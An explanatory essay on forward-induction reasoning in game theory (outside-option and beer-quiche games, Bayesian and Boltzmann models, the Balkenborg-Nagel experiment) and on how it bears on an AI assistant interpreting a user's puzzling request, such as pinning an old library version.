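# Forward induction and how AI assistants should read a user's puzzling choices

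## The problem: a choice that looks wrong

Forward induction is a form of reasoning in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. A player who uses it treats another player's unexpected move as deliberate and asks what purpose that player must have had. AI assistants face a similar problem. Users sometimes ask for things that look worse for them than an obvious alternative, and the assistant has to act on some interpretation of their reasons.

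A developer tells a coding assistant to pin a software library to version 2.3.1, meaning to use only that version. Version 2.3.4 is out and, according to its release notes, fixes a bug in 2.3.1. The instruction is a puzzling choice, which is an action that looks worse for the person than an available alternative, given what the observer believes about their aims.

The pin may be a signal, which the developer chose partly so that the assistant would draw a conclusion from it. Someone who writes "2.3.1, not the latest" plainly knows about newer releases, and may expect the assistant to infer that those won't do and that it should leave the neighbouring packages alone too. The pin may instead have a hidden reason, an aim or fact that the assistant doesn't know and that makes the choice sensible. Perhaps the newer version breaks the project's tests, and the developer wrote the number only to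 keep the build working, without meaning to inform anyone. Or the pin may be a mistake, a choice the developer would not have made without a false belief, a faulty plan, a confused goal or a slip in execution. Perhaps they copied the number from an old tutorial.

An assistant should comply when a puzzling choice is a signal or has a hidden reason, and correct it when it is a mistake. It still matters whether the choice is a signal or has a hidden reason, because that affects what the assistant does next. *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, a chapter on the philosophy of language, describes a speaker's meaning as a special kind of intention, part of which is that the hearer recognise that intention. If the developer's choice of version 2.3.1 was a signal, an assistant that pins it as told and then upgrades four neighbouring packages may have missed what the developer meant. A developer with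 a hidden reason wasn't trying to communicate anything through the choice and was counting only on the assistant to comply.

Developers' accounts suggest that hidden reasons are common. In *Dependency Smells in JavaScript Projects*, Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues (2020) asked developers why they had replaced a flexible version range with something else. Seven answered about pins, some with more than one reason. Five named breaking changes, meaning updates that stop dependent code from working. Three did not trust package maintainers to follow the numbering convention that should mark such updates, and one was protecting the compatibility of an indirect dependency. One did not know the convention, which is the only answer that looks like a mistake. The sample is tiny, however, and the researchers deliberately picked developers who had used a range before and so probably knew about the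 alternative to pinning. Mistakes are likely more common among pins in general.

Each misreading does a different kind of harm. An assistant that obeys a mistaken pin leaves the bug in place, and the damage can be large. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) cites the 2017 Equifax breach, in which attackers accessed sensitive data on over 140 million consumers after the company had gone more than two months without adopting an available patch for the Apache Struts library. In the paper's own study of Maven, the main repository for Java packages, over 60% of the projects that used popular libraries had an outdated version when a newer compatible one existed. Upgrading would have reduced known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases and added some in 3%.

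That favours upgrading on security grounds, but the comparison leaves out broken builds, which are the main thing developers say they are avoiding. One developer in the JavaScript survey spent a day debugging after newer versions of a package broke the project's tests, and never found the root cause. An assistant that overrides a sound pin can cause its user the same trouble. The Maven figures are also a poor guide to how often an explicit instruction is wrong. Maven pins versions by default, so nobody may have looked at an old version number in a project file for years, whereas the developer in the example has just typed it.

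The assistant's own preference in versions isn't a safe standard either, and a pin can look wrong to an assistant because the assistant is mistaken. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies (2026)* tested ten language models and found that when they wrote version numbers into their code, between 37% and 56% of tasks had at least one publicly catalogued vulnerability. The same few bad versions appeared across all ten model families. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making (2026)* compares coding agents with people over 117,062 real dependency changes and reports a net security impact of −98 for the agents and +1,316 for the humans. These are totals, not rates, so the signs mean more than the sizes.

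In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". To decide when a question is appropriate, the assistant has to estimate how likely a mistake is and what kind of mistake it would be.

Four kinds of mistake matter here. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) model errors of plan, goal and execution, and mention false beliefs as another source of mistakes.

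- In a mistake of belief, the person acts sensibly on a false picture of the world, as when the developer thinks 2.3.1 is the newest release.
- In a mistake of plan, the person looks too few steps ahead, like someone who locks themselves out because they left without their keys.
- In a mistake of goal, the person briefly confuses what they want with something similar, such as spelling "paer" when the word they are after is "pear".
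- In a mistake of execution, the plan is fine and the hand slips, so that 2.3.4 comes out as 2.3.1.

Mistakes of belief are the hardest to see from outside, because the person's actions are consistent with one another. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) observe in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that actions that are poor in the real world may be nearly optimal given the person's own idea of how the world works. Their method estimates that idea from behaviour, which let them more accurately infer what users wanted, both in simulation and in a study with 12 participants.

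### Three accounts of the person being watched

Game theorists have two main ways to treat an unexpected move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, describe forward induction as resting on the assumption that such moves "result from purposeful choices". The observer assumes the other player is rational until the evidence contradicts this, and uses the past move to infer what the player intends next. Under backward induction, a player solves the game from its end, so earlier moves carry no information about later ones. Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, describes this as taking past choices for granted. Someone reasoning backward can attribute a surprise to a tremble, an unintended move made with small probability, and carry on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*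 considers this acceptable after a single surprise but less so when surprises are frequent or systematic.

Forward induction rests on the strong assumptions that the person being observed is choosing well by their own standards and that the observer already knows roughly what that person stands to gain from each outcome. Game theorists are still working out how much to rely on this kind of reasoning. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, notes that the beliefs behind sequential equilibrium, a standard solution concept, depend on the shape of the game tree and not on the payoffs. Milchtaich calls it an obvious requirement that beliefs about a player's past deviations should fit that player's interests.

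According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words. The hearer starts by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which Grice spelled out in a set of maxims. *Grice's System*, a course handout, lists them: give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear and brief. When an utterance seems to break a maxim, the hearer asks what the speaker must be thinking for it to make sense. A developer who only wanted the library installed had no need to name a version, so if they are giving no more information than the job requires, the version matters. Implicature suits signals best because it assumes a cooperative speaker who is addressing the hearer and relies on the hearer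 to work out what is meant. It is much less useful for interpreting someone who doesn't know that anyone is watching.

Inverse planning, a method from cognitive science, works even when the person being observed isn't acting for an audience. The observer imagines a planner with various goals and beliefs, and infers the ones that would have led to the observed actions. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, give the example of a colleague walking towards the office kitchen with a mug. An onlooker can infer that she wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen, even if the onlooker knows it has just run out. This inference relies on what Pöppel and Kopp call the principle of rationality, that people act so as to get what they want. The colleague's action makes sense given what she believes, so the account can accommodate her false belief, but it needs an addition to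 explain a slip or a muddled goal.

These literatures have mostly developed separately. No published work appears to apply forward induction, under that name, to AI assistants. The closest overview, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models (2025)*, covers related topics, such as using games to test the strategic reasoning of language models and using the models to turn real situations into formal games. Inverse planning has been taken up most in AI research, where researchers use closely related methods to learn what people want from what they do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* cites work that extends the same model of choice to what people say.

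### Two formulas

Weighing a mistake against a deliberate choice is a problem in probability, and Bayes' rule handles it. Let "deliberate" cover both signals and hidden reasons. Then:

```
P(deliberate | choice)     P(deliberate)     P(choice | deliberate)
----------------------  =  -------------  ×  ----------------------
P(mistake | choice)        P(mistake)        P(choice | mistake)
```

The posterior odds, on the left, are how much likelier "deliberate" is than "mistake" once the observer has seen the choice. They equal the prior odds, from before the choice, times the ratio of how probable the choice is under each explanation. The formula comes from writing Bayes' rule once for each explanation and dividing one by the other, which cancels the overall probability of the choice. This helps because computing that probability means summing over every mental state the person might be in,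 which Pöppel and Kopp note quickly becomes intractable.

Part of the difficulty remains in estimating the top right-hand term, the probability of the choice given "deliberate". This is an average over all the reasons a person might have, weighted by how common each is. An assistant that can think of few good reasons for using an old version will set this term too low and see mistakes where there are none.

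The bottom term needs the same care, because the four kinds of mistake lead to different behavior. Suppose the developer types 2.3.1 in three separate files, and typing slips put the wrong number in one file out of a hundred. If slips are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million, so the repetition all but rules out a slip. It doesn't rule out a false belief, because a developer who thinks 2.3.1 is the newest release will also type it three times.

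To fill in these terms an observer needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is Boltzmann rationality. It makes better actions exponentially more likely while leaving some room for worse ones:

```
P(a) ∝ exp(beta × value of a)
```

The number beta, which is zero or higher, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as beta grows without limit, their probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

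Suppose a commuter has two roads to work, and the short one is worth one unit more than the long one. With a beta of 0.5, the commuter takes the short road 62% of the time. With a beta of 5, the commuter takes it 99.3% of the time. Now suppose there is a 1 in 21 chance (prior odds of 1 to 20) that the commuter has a hidden reason, such as a parcel to collect, that makes the long road worth one unit more than the short one. If an observer sees the commuter take the long road, a beta of 5 makes that choice about 148 times as likely with the parcel as without it, so the posterior odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of a hidden reason. With a beta of 0.5, the choice is only 1.65 times as likely with the parcel, and the odds are still about 12 to 1 against a hidden reason.

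So the same detour is strong evidence about a careful person and almost none about a careless one. An observer who sets beta too high will mistake slips for deliberate choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards (2022)* shows that overestimating beta is particularly harmful in systems that learn people's aims from their choices, including when people's errors do not follow the Boltzmann pattern.

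Another weakness of a single fixed beta is that it treats all error as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality (2026)* raises this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of its outputs. It proposes lowering beta where a bias is likely to have distorted someone's judgement. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* adds that Boltzmann rationality doesn't model learning either, so an observer watching a beginner has to model separately how the beginner's estimates improve.

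Of the four kinds of mistake, the standard model really covers only mistakes in execution. Alanqary and colleagues showed people an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words known in advance. When the blocks read "paer", people thought the agent was aiming for "pear". A Boltzmann observer, which can't represent an agent carefully following a mistaken plan, gave a higher probability to a word like "reap" because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

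## A player who gives up a sure payoff: the theory

The standard example of forward induction is a game with an outside option, which is a sure payoff that a player can take instead of entering a game. Player 1 moves first. If she takes the outside option, she and Player 2 get 2 each. If she enters, each of them picks A or B without seeing the other's pick. Both want to match, but she would rather match on A and he would rather match on B. Man (2009), in *Forward Induction Equilibrium*, uses these payoffs (hers come first):

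```
                            Player 2 plays A   Player 2 plays B
Player 1 stays out               2, 2               2, 2
Player 1 enters, plays A         3, 1               0, 0
Player 1 enters, plays B         0, 0               1, 3
```

Suppose Player 2 had assumed that if Player 1 ever entered, they would both play B. Player 1's entry is then puzzling, because she seems to have given up a sure payoff of 2 to get 1. Forward induction explains it as follows.

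1. If she enters and plays B, she gets 1 at most. Staying out gets her 2 whatever he does, so staying out strictly dominates that plan.
2. If she enters and plays A, she gets 3 when he also plays A and nothing when he doesn't. This beats staying out if she thinks the chance of his playing A is above 2/3.
3. So if she entered on purpose and knows the payoffs, she is playing A.
4. Against A, he gets 1 by playing A and nothing by playing B. He should play A.
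5. If she can foresee all this, she enters and gets 3.

Player 2 ends up with 1, less than the 2 he would have had if she had stayed out. Once she is in, playing A is the best he can do, but only if he is fairly sure that she will play A too. If he thinks she will do so with probability p, his expected payoff is p from A and 3(1 − p) from B, so he should play A only when p is above 3/4.

### One slip or two

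The game has another solution, in which Player 1 stays out because Player 2 would respond to entry with B. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own plan. Player 1 would get at most 1 by entering, and Player 2 never has to carry out his plan.

Backward induction does not rule this equilibrium out. A player reasoning backward first solves the coordination game as if it stood alone. That game has three equilibria: both play A, both play B, or both randomise. When they randomise, she plays A three times in four and he plays it one time in four, which gives each of them 3/4 on average. Entering is worth 1 to her if they expect to play B and 3/4 if they expect to randomise, so in either case she takes the 2. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, attribute the general rule to Reinhard Selten, who in 1965 required an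 equilibrium of a whole game to contain an equilibrium of every part that could be a game in its own right.

Player 2 still needs some explanation if Player 1 does enter. Selten provided one in 1975, which he called trembles. Suppose Player 1 plans to stay out, and to play B if she does enter, and suppose each of her choices independently goes wrong one time in a hundred. If Player 2 sees her enter, he concludes that her first choice went wrong. She will play A only if her second choice goes wrong too, so he puts the chance of A at 1%, far below the 75% he needs before playing A himself, and plays B. He still plays B as the error rate shrinks towards zero, so trembles don't rule out the outcome (2, 2).

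On this view, the forward-induction reading assumes too much, because it has her departing from her plan twice when one departure would explain what he saw. Milchtaich notes that in a closely related game, the only belief consistent with the first player's original plan, in the sense that sequential equilibrium requires, is that she follows the rest of the plan after entering. But the simplest explanation isn't always the most convincing, since the departure he saw may hint at another he can't see.

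### Costly mistakes

Selten's trembles put no restriction on which mistakes are more common. In 1978 Roger Myerson proposed one, called proper equilibrium, in which costlier mistakes are rarer. If one plan is strictly worse than another, given what the other player is doing, then

```
P(worse plan) ≤ ε × P(better plan),   with ε shrinking to zero
```

This doesn't rescue forward induction. Entering and playing B is the one plan that can never beat staying out, but how bad a mistake is depends on what Player 2 is going to do. If he is going to play B, Player 1 gets 2 by staying out, 1 by entering and playing B, and 0 by entering and playing A. Entering and playing A is then the worse mistake, so it has to be the rarer one. Player 2 therefore takes an entrant to be playing B and plays B himself, so (2, 2) is a proper equilibrium outcome.

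Boltzmann rationality also makes costly mistakes rarer, but there the size of the cost matters. In a proper equilibrium only the ranking counts, so that a plan that is worse by a penny becomes vanishingly rare next to the better one, where the Boltzmann model would make it only slightly less likely. If Player 1 thinks Player 2 will play A with probability q, then A is worth 3q to her after entry and B is worth 1 − q, and the model gives

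```
P(enters, plays A)
------------------  =  exp(beta × (4q − 1))
P(enters, plays B)
```

At q = 0 this ratio is below one for any positive beta, which agrees with the proper equilibrium. However, Player 2 may not know q, in which case Player 1's entry is evidence about it. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 90% chance that she expects B for certain and a 10% chance that she expects A for certain. With a beta of 5, she enters 0.7% of the time if she expects B and 99.3% of the time if she expects A. Once he sees her enter, the odds are about 16 to 1 that she expected A, and the probability that she is now playing A is 94%, so he should play A. With a beta of 0.5, the entry rates are 49% if she expects B and 67% if she expects A. The probability that she is playing A after entering is then only 44%, so he should play B.

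So an observer can reach the forward-induction conclusion by ordinary Bayesian reasoning if he thinks that the other player is careful and that there is some chance she expects A.

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, whose 1986 paper gave forward induction its name, instead strengthened the test that a solution has to pass. Selten had asked only that an equilibrium survive some pattern of small trembles. As Hillas and Kohlberg describe it, Kohlberg and Mertens looked for sets of equilibria that survive every such pattern, meaning that the game with trembles always has an equilibrium close to the set. The outcome (2, 2) does not survive if Player 1 slips into "enter, play A" ten times as often as into "enter, play B". After entry, Player 2 puts the chance of A at 10/11 and plays A, so Player 1 prefers to enter on purpose.

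In 1989 Eric van Damme argued for a stronger requirement. If a player can take an outside option or enter a game, and only one equilibrium of that game pays her more than the option, then the only plausible outcome is that she enters and they play that equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg aren't convinced, and van Damme's own example shows why. The outside option again pays 2. After entry Player 1 chooses up or down, and Player 2 has three replies. Only one equilibrium of the inner game pays her more than 2, and in it she plays up and gets 3. But down would also get her 3 if Player 2 picked his middle reply, so if she wrongly expected that reply, she could sensibly enter and play down. Since two plans could beat the outside option, rather than one as in the original game, he can't tell from her entry which one she is following.

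### Which belief to give up

The idea of strong belief, which Battigalli and Siniscalchi use to define forward induction, makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and remain certain at every later point that is consistent with it. In symbols, for an event E,

```
SB(E) = the intersection of B_h(E) over all histories h consistent with E
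```

where a history h is a sequence of moves so far and B_h(E) means that the player would be certain of E after seeing h. Let E be "Player 1 is rational". Entry is consistent with E, because a rational player might enter and play A. So if Player 2 strongly believes in her rationality, he has to go on believing in it after she enters, and he plays A. If she is rational and certain that he reasons this way, she enters.

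Without strong belief, the outcome (2, 2) can occur even when both players are rational, each is certain at the start that the other is rational, each is certain that the other is certain, and so on. Player 2 gives up his belief in player 1's rationality when she enters. He began by believing that she is rational and that she expects him to play B, which together imply that she stays out. Her entry shows that at least one of these beliefs is false, but not which. Someone reasoning by forward induction keeps the belief that she is rational and drops the belief about what she expects. Someone who treats entry as a slip does the opposite. They disagree about which belief to revise first, and neither choice is a logical error.

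Battigalli's related best-rationalization principle, which underlies a solution concept due to David Pearce, applies when even a charitable reading fails. The observer credits the other player with the highest degree of strategic sophistication that still fits what she has done. Battigalli and Siniscalchi illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Stopping at the first turn pays (1, 0), at the second (0, 2), at the third (3, 1) and at the fourth (2, 4), and if nobody stops they get (5, 3). Player 2 at first expects Player 1 to stop at once. If she continues, he still supposes that she is rational and thinks he is too, but that she has underestimated how well he understands her and so expects him to continue. She would then plan to stop at the third turn, so he stops at the second and gets 2 instead of 1.

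Govindan and Wilson (2009), in *On Forward Induction*, start from the outcome that everyone expects. They call a plan relevant to an outcome if it is an optimal reply in at least one equilibrium with that outcome. The outcome satisfies forward induction if it results from some equilibrium in which players believe that the others are following relevant plans at every point those plans could have reached. Man describes a relevant plan as one that a sensible player could adopt if she knew the expected outcome but wasn't sure what would happen after a departure from it.

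The outcome (2, 2) fails the test. Player 1 is willing to stay out as long as Player 2 would play A with probability 2/3 or less. At exactly 2/3, entering and playing A also pays her 2, so that plan is relevant, while entering and playing B never is. After entry, Player 2 must therefore believe that she is playing A, so he plays A for certain, and she no longer wants to stay out. *Strong Forward Induction* (Zheng, 2017) points out that this definition can let an observer think a dominated plan more likely than a plan that dominates it, and proposes a stricter version.

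### Solving the inner game on its own

Both players choosing B is an equilibrium of the coordination game, and nothing would count against it if they had started in that game. Forward induction rules it out only because of how they got there, so forward induction breaks the rule that players can solve the coordination game as if it stood alone. Following that rule means ignoring information about how the game was reached. Man sees no philosophical or decision-theoretic reason to do so and thinks the rule should be dropped.

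Hillas and Kohlberg argue that the conflict is smaller than it looks, because backward induction leads to the same answer once the game is drawn differently. Their example has slightly different payoffs, but the method also works here. Player 1 gets one more plan, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of taking the outside option and a 1/4 chance of entering and playing A. This gives her nothing new, since she could already do it by rolling dice. In the redrawn game, she first accepts or refuses the sure 2. If she refuses, she chooses between playing A, playing B and the lottery.

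The lottery pays her 2.25 if Player 2 plays A and 1.5 if he plays B, while playing B pays her 0 and 1. So the lottery strictly dominates B even in the part of the game that follows her refusal. Once B is ruled out for her, Player 2 does better with A, whether she has chosen A or the lottery. Both playing A is now the only equilibrium of that part, so backward induction leads her to refuse the sure 2, which is the same answer forward induction gives.

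Govindan and Wilson prove a general result of this kind for two-player games, except those with special coincidences among the payoffs. They consider all the game trees that reduce to the same table of plans and payoffs once redundant plans are removed. If an outcome results from a sequential equilibrium in every one of these trees, it satisfies forward induction. So anyone who accepts backward induction and thinks that redrawing the tree in these ways shouldn't matter has to accept forward induction in these games. Hillas and Kohlberg report that Selten avoided this conclusion by denying that redrawing is harmless, arguing that reducing a tree to a table loses information. Man responds to this kind of view by asking which redrawing step would change the players' reasoning.

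Man's argument against solving the inner game on its own seems strong. A player who has watched someone turn down a sure payoff of 2 has learned something, and it would be odd to ignore it. But how much he has learned depends on how careful he thinks she is.

### Unknown aims: beer and quiche

So far Player 2 has known what Player 1 wants and has been unsure what she will do. An assistant faced with a puzzling request is usually unsure what the user wants. The best-known game of this kind is the beer-quiche game of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps (1987). Player 1 is either strong, with probability 0.9, or weak, and only he knows which. He orders beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the order and decides whether to challenge him to a duel, which Player 2 wants to do only if Player 1 is more likely weak than strong. Strong types prefer beer and weak types prefer quiche. In the usual version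 the preferred breakfast is worth 1 and avoiding a duel is worth 2, so Player 1's payoffs are:

```
                   no duel    duel
Strong, beer          3         1
Strong, quiche        2         0
Weak,   quiche        3         1
Weak,   beer          2         0
```

In one equilibrium, both types order quiche, and Player 2 would challenge anyone who ordered beer. The weak type gets 3 and the strong type gets 2. The equilibrium holds because Player 2 believes a beer drinker is probably weak, and since nobody orders beer, Player 2 never sees evidence against that belief.

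But this belief is strange, because only the strong type could gain by ordering beer. The weak type already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while the strong type gets 2 and could get 3. Player 2 should therefore take a beer drinker to be strong and leave him alone. Strong types would then order beer, so the equilibrium fails.

The intuitive criterion tests an equilibrium by considering each unexpected move. The observer rules out every type of sender that would do worse by making the move than in the equilibrium, whatever reasonable response the observer chose. The equilibrium fails if one of the remaining types would be sure to gain from the move once the observer had ruled out the others. Battigalli and Siniscalchi derive the criterion from strong belief, with the observer maintaining belief in both the sender's rationality and the expected path of play.

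In another equilibrium, both types order beer and Player 2 challenges anyone who orders quiche. This equilibrium passes the test because a strong type would lose by switching to quiche, so Player 2 can reasonably take a quiche eater to be weak. Weak types order beer too, so he learns nothing from that order and still puts the chance of a strong opponent at 90%.

Milchtaich reaches the same verdict with a stricter equilibrium concept. In an agnostic sequential equilibrium, players' strategies must be best responses under every belief consistent with the equilibrium, while ordinary sequential equilibrium requires this for only one such belief. Neither beer-quiche equilibrium meets this standard at first, because an unexpected breakfast could come from either type. The beer equilibrium meets it once the intuitive criterion has removed the unreasonable beliefs. In Milchtaich's variant of the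 outside-option game, both equilibria meet the standard from the start. None of the beliefs that the concept allows includes the second departure that forward induction relies on, so requiring best responses under all of them eliminates neither equilibrium.

An assistant could reason about the developer's pin in the same way if the developer knew about the newer version, since only someone with a reason to avoid that version would gain by naming an old one. Everyone in Cho and Kreps's game knows the available options, but a developer might wrongly believe that 2.3.1 is the newest release and so also expect to gain by asking for it. To handle that case, the observer has to include people with false beliefs among the types, and the criterion doesn't specify which people to include.

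### Where the argument gives way

Forward induction requires the observer to know the mover's payoffs, and this requirement is easily broken. Suppose some players dislike the outside option for a hidden reason and value it at only 0.5. Such a player does better by entering and playing B if she expects Player 2 to play B. If more than a quarter of the people who enter will play B, Player 2 should play B as well. Hillas and Kohlberg report two more general results, one by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine and the other by Philip Reny. If a surprising move can mean that the mover is irrational or has different payoffs from those assumed, then every equilibrium that survives trembles in the table of plans can be sustained, so (2, 2) is possible again. Forward induction is therefore most convincing when the observer is surer of what the other person wants than of what she plans to do,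 and an assistant often isn't in that position.

The observer must also be able to think of a sensible reason for the move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show this by restricting Player 1's possible beliefs so that she always expects Player 2 to play B. No rational player with those beliefs would enter. If she does enter, Player 2 can only conclude that she is irrational, and strong belief in her rationality no longer constrains what he thinks she will do next. He can then reasonably play B. He has applied forward induction correctly but doesn't reach its usual conclusion, because none of the beliefs he thinks she might hold would justify entering.

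A third requirement is that the mover expects to be understood. Entering and playing A is worthwhile for Player 1 only if she thinks Player 2 will probably play A, and she may have had another reason to enter. Gul and Pearce's *Forward Induction and Public Randomization* (1992) describes one. The outside option gives each player 7, and Player 1 gets 10 from her favourite equilibrium of the inner game and 1 from the other. After she enters, both players see a random signal, which they use to coordinate on her favourite two-thirds of the time. Entry is then worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7 to her, the same as the outside option. She might enter because she is indifferent, so Player 2 can't infer that she is playing for 10. In the game with payoffs of 2, 3 and 1, a fair coin would likewise make entry worth 2, the same as the outside option.

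Gul and Pearce address the objection that Player 2 should look for an explanation on which Player 1 gains by entering. They have Player 1 enter with a small probability in equilibrium, so entry is no longer a surprise and needs no special explanation. They extend the result to a large class of games with several stages and conclude that forward induction on its own rarely rules out much. How far this matters in practice depends on whether people coordinate on a shared signal at the right moment. Gul and Pearce think such signals are everywhere, but both players also have to expect each other to use the same one in the same way, which is a lot to assume about strangers.

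Even when all three requirements seem to hold, the conclusion depends on the social setting. In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) imagine the outside-option game in a society with a "lady's choice" convention. Bob decides whether to enter the game with Ann. Everyone thinks that Ann will go for her own best payoff if she gets to move, and everyone knows that everyone thinks this. Bob therefore stays out, even if both players are rational and strongly believe in each other's rationality at every level. Given these beliefs, no rational Bob would enter, so Ann could not infer his intentions from his entry. In a society with no such restriction on beliefs, the same reasoning leads him to enter and get his favourite outcome.

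Battigalli and Friedenberg describe everything that forward-induction reasoning allows across all such settings. They look for sets of plans, one for each player, that support each other. Each plan in a player's set must be a best reply to some belief the player holds, and that belief must strongly favour the other player's set. The set must also include every other plan that is a best reply to that belief. The outside-option game has three such pairs of sets. Bob stays out in two and enters in the third.

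The setting doesn't always matter. In a three-turn version of the stop-or-continue game, Battigalli and Friedenberg find that the first player stops at once in every setting. But in the outside-option game the theory allows both readings of entry, so we need experiments to find out which one people adopt when they see someone turn down a sure payoff or burn money before a game.

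## What people infer from a costly first move: the experiments

Laboratory tests of forward induction usually have two students play the outside-option game, or a similar one, for small sums of money. Economists call the inner game, in which each player prefers a different way of matching, the battle of the sexes. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, found that the outside option changed how people played but found only limited support for forward induction as the reason.

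Their rival explanation is a focal point, a solution that stands out so that people expect each other to choose it. Only one of the two players has the outside option, and that difference may be enough for both to settle on the outcome she likes best, whether or not anyone thinks about what she gave up. People do coordinate on cues this slight. In battle-of-the-sexes experiments, describing one player as the first mover helps, even when the second player can't see the first move and the order should make no difference.

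Shrinking the outside option is one way to separate the explanations. In the game from the last section, entry rules out B only because the option pays more than the 1 that Player 1 could get from B. If the option paid 0.5, we could infer very little about her plans from her entering, but she would still be the only player with an option. *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) reviews several relevant experiments, many of which support forward induction. In others, the outcome that forward induction predicts also appeared in games where it made no prediction, or appeared only when a simple dominance argument led to the same prediction.

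Balkenborg and Nagel also report that forward induction tends to predict people's choices well when they see the game as a sequence of moves and badly when they see a table of plans and payoffs. The two formats contain the same choices, so a theory that uses only the table can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a table makes it harder to notice that someone has turned down an option.

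### A sure seven or a bid for nine

Balkenborg and Nagel's own experiment used a game that Reinhard Selten had designed, in which the two kinds of induction give different answers and the inner game has an obvious fair solution. The first player's payoff comes first:

```
                                   Second player     Second player
                                   picks unequal     picks equal
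First player takes the option          7, 4              7, 4
First player enters, picks unequal     9, 3              0, 0
First player enters, picks equal       0, 0              6, 6
```

If both players regard the equal split as the natural way to play the inner game, the first player expects 6 from entering and takes the 7 instead. By forward induction, however, an entrant must be after the 9, because entering and picking the equal split yields at most 6, less than the 7 they turned down. The second player should therefore accept 3, since the alternative is nothing.

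The experiment ran in Bonn in 1989 and 1990 with 154 students, mostly of economics and law, in 13 sessions. Each student kept the same role for 50 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner. At the start of each round, the computer made the outside option available with 50% probability, so the same people played the inner game both with and without it.

When the option was available, first players took it in 1,659 of 1,883 plays, or 88%. The forward-induction outcome, in which the first player enters and both pick the unequal split, occurred 29 times, which is under 2%. But entry did go along with different behaviour:

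| | No option available | After the first player gave up the option |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plays | 1,817 | 224 |
| First player picked the unequal split | 11% | 57% |
| Second player picked the unequal split | 4% | 18% |
| Both picked the equal split | 86% | 38% |
| The two picks did not match | 13% | 49% |

The option raised the figure from 11% to 57% by removing most of the first players who would have been content with 6, since they now took the 7. It did not make first players greedier. Across all plays with the option, only 7% of first players entered and went for the 9, fewer than the 11% who tried for it without the option. Entrants were therefore an unusual group, and second players seem to have partly noticed.

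Most of these choices came from people who had already learned how others in the room behaved. In the first round, half of all plays ended in neither the sure 7 nor, in games without the option, the equal split. After round 15, that share never exceeded 13.5%. The results are therefore a better guide to the conventions groups settle into than to how someone interprets a stranger's surprising move the first time.

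### Whether the second player should have believed it

A second player who sees an entry has to estimate the probability p that the entrant has picked the unequal split. Picking it himself earns him 3 if he is right, and picking the equal split earns him 6 if the entrant picked that. So he should read entry as a bid for the 9 only if

```
3p > 6(1 − p),   which means   p > 2/3
```

In fact, 128 of the 224 entrants (57%) were bidding for the 9. At that rate, the second player could expect an average of 1.71 from the unequal split and 2.57 from the equal split, so the 82% of second-player choices that ignored the signal were right on average. The most likely reading of a move isn't always the best one to act on, because one mistake can do more harm than the other.

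But the sessions varied widely around that average. In six of the 13 sessions, entrants went for the 9 in 98 of 112 entries, or 88%. Second players in those sessions would have earned 2.63 on average by going along and 0.75 by holding out for the equal split, yet they went along only 21% of the time. In the other seven sessions, just 27% of entrants went for the 9, and second players went along 15% of the time. So second players behaved almost the same way whether the signal was reliable or not, and in nearly half the sessions this cost them money.

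Second players in the six sessions had little to learn from, because entries were so rare that each player met only about three in 50 rounds. Some learning showed up afterwards, when the experimenters asked everyone to write out complete plans for the game. The more often first players in a session had entered and gone for the 9, the more often second players in that session now planned to accept it (a rank correlation of 0.63). Even then, they never accepted often enough for a bid for the 9 to beat the sure 7.

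### Entrants who could not gain

The other 96 entrants, 43% of the total, picked the equal split. They had turned down 7 for a chance at 6, the one plan that forward induction rules out at the first step. Some of these choices were probably mistakes. But in three sessions certain players made this choice repeatedly, which suggests a hidden reason, and fairness is the obvious candidate.

Balkenborg and Nagel examine this with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. A player who gets x while the other gets y values the result at

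```
x − α × max(0, y − x) − β × max(0, x − y)
```

where α measures how much the player minds having less than the other and β how much they mind having more. The outside option is then worth 7 − 3β to the first player and the equal split is worth 6, so anyone with a β above 1/3 would rather have the equal split. For the second player, the unequal split is worth 3 − 6α, so anyone with an α above 1/2 would prefer that both get nothing.

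With these preferences, the same style of reasoning that made entry a bid for the 9 makes it an offer of equality:

1. Some second players will never accept the 3.
2. If more than two in nine are like that, a bid for the 9 earns less than 7 on average, so no sensible first player enters to make one.
3. An entrant must therefore want the equal split, and even a selfish second player should pick it.
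4. First players who care enough about fairness enter, and everyone else takes the 7.

Fehr and Schmidt estimated from other experiments that between 40% and 70% of people would refuse a split this uneven, well above two in nine. So a second player who reasons carefully about a surprising move can reach opposite conclusions, depending on what he thinks people care about. This is the problem of unknown payoffs from the last section.

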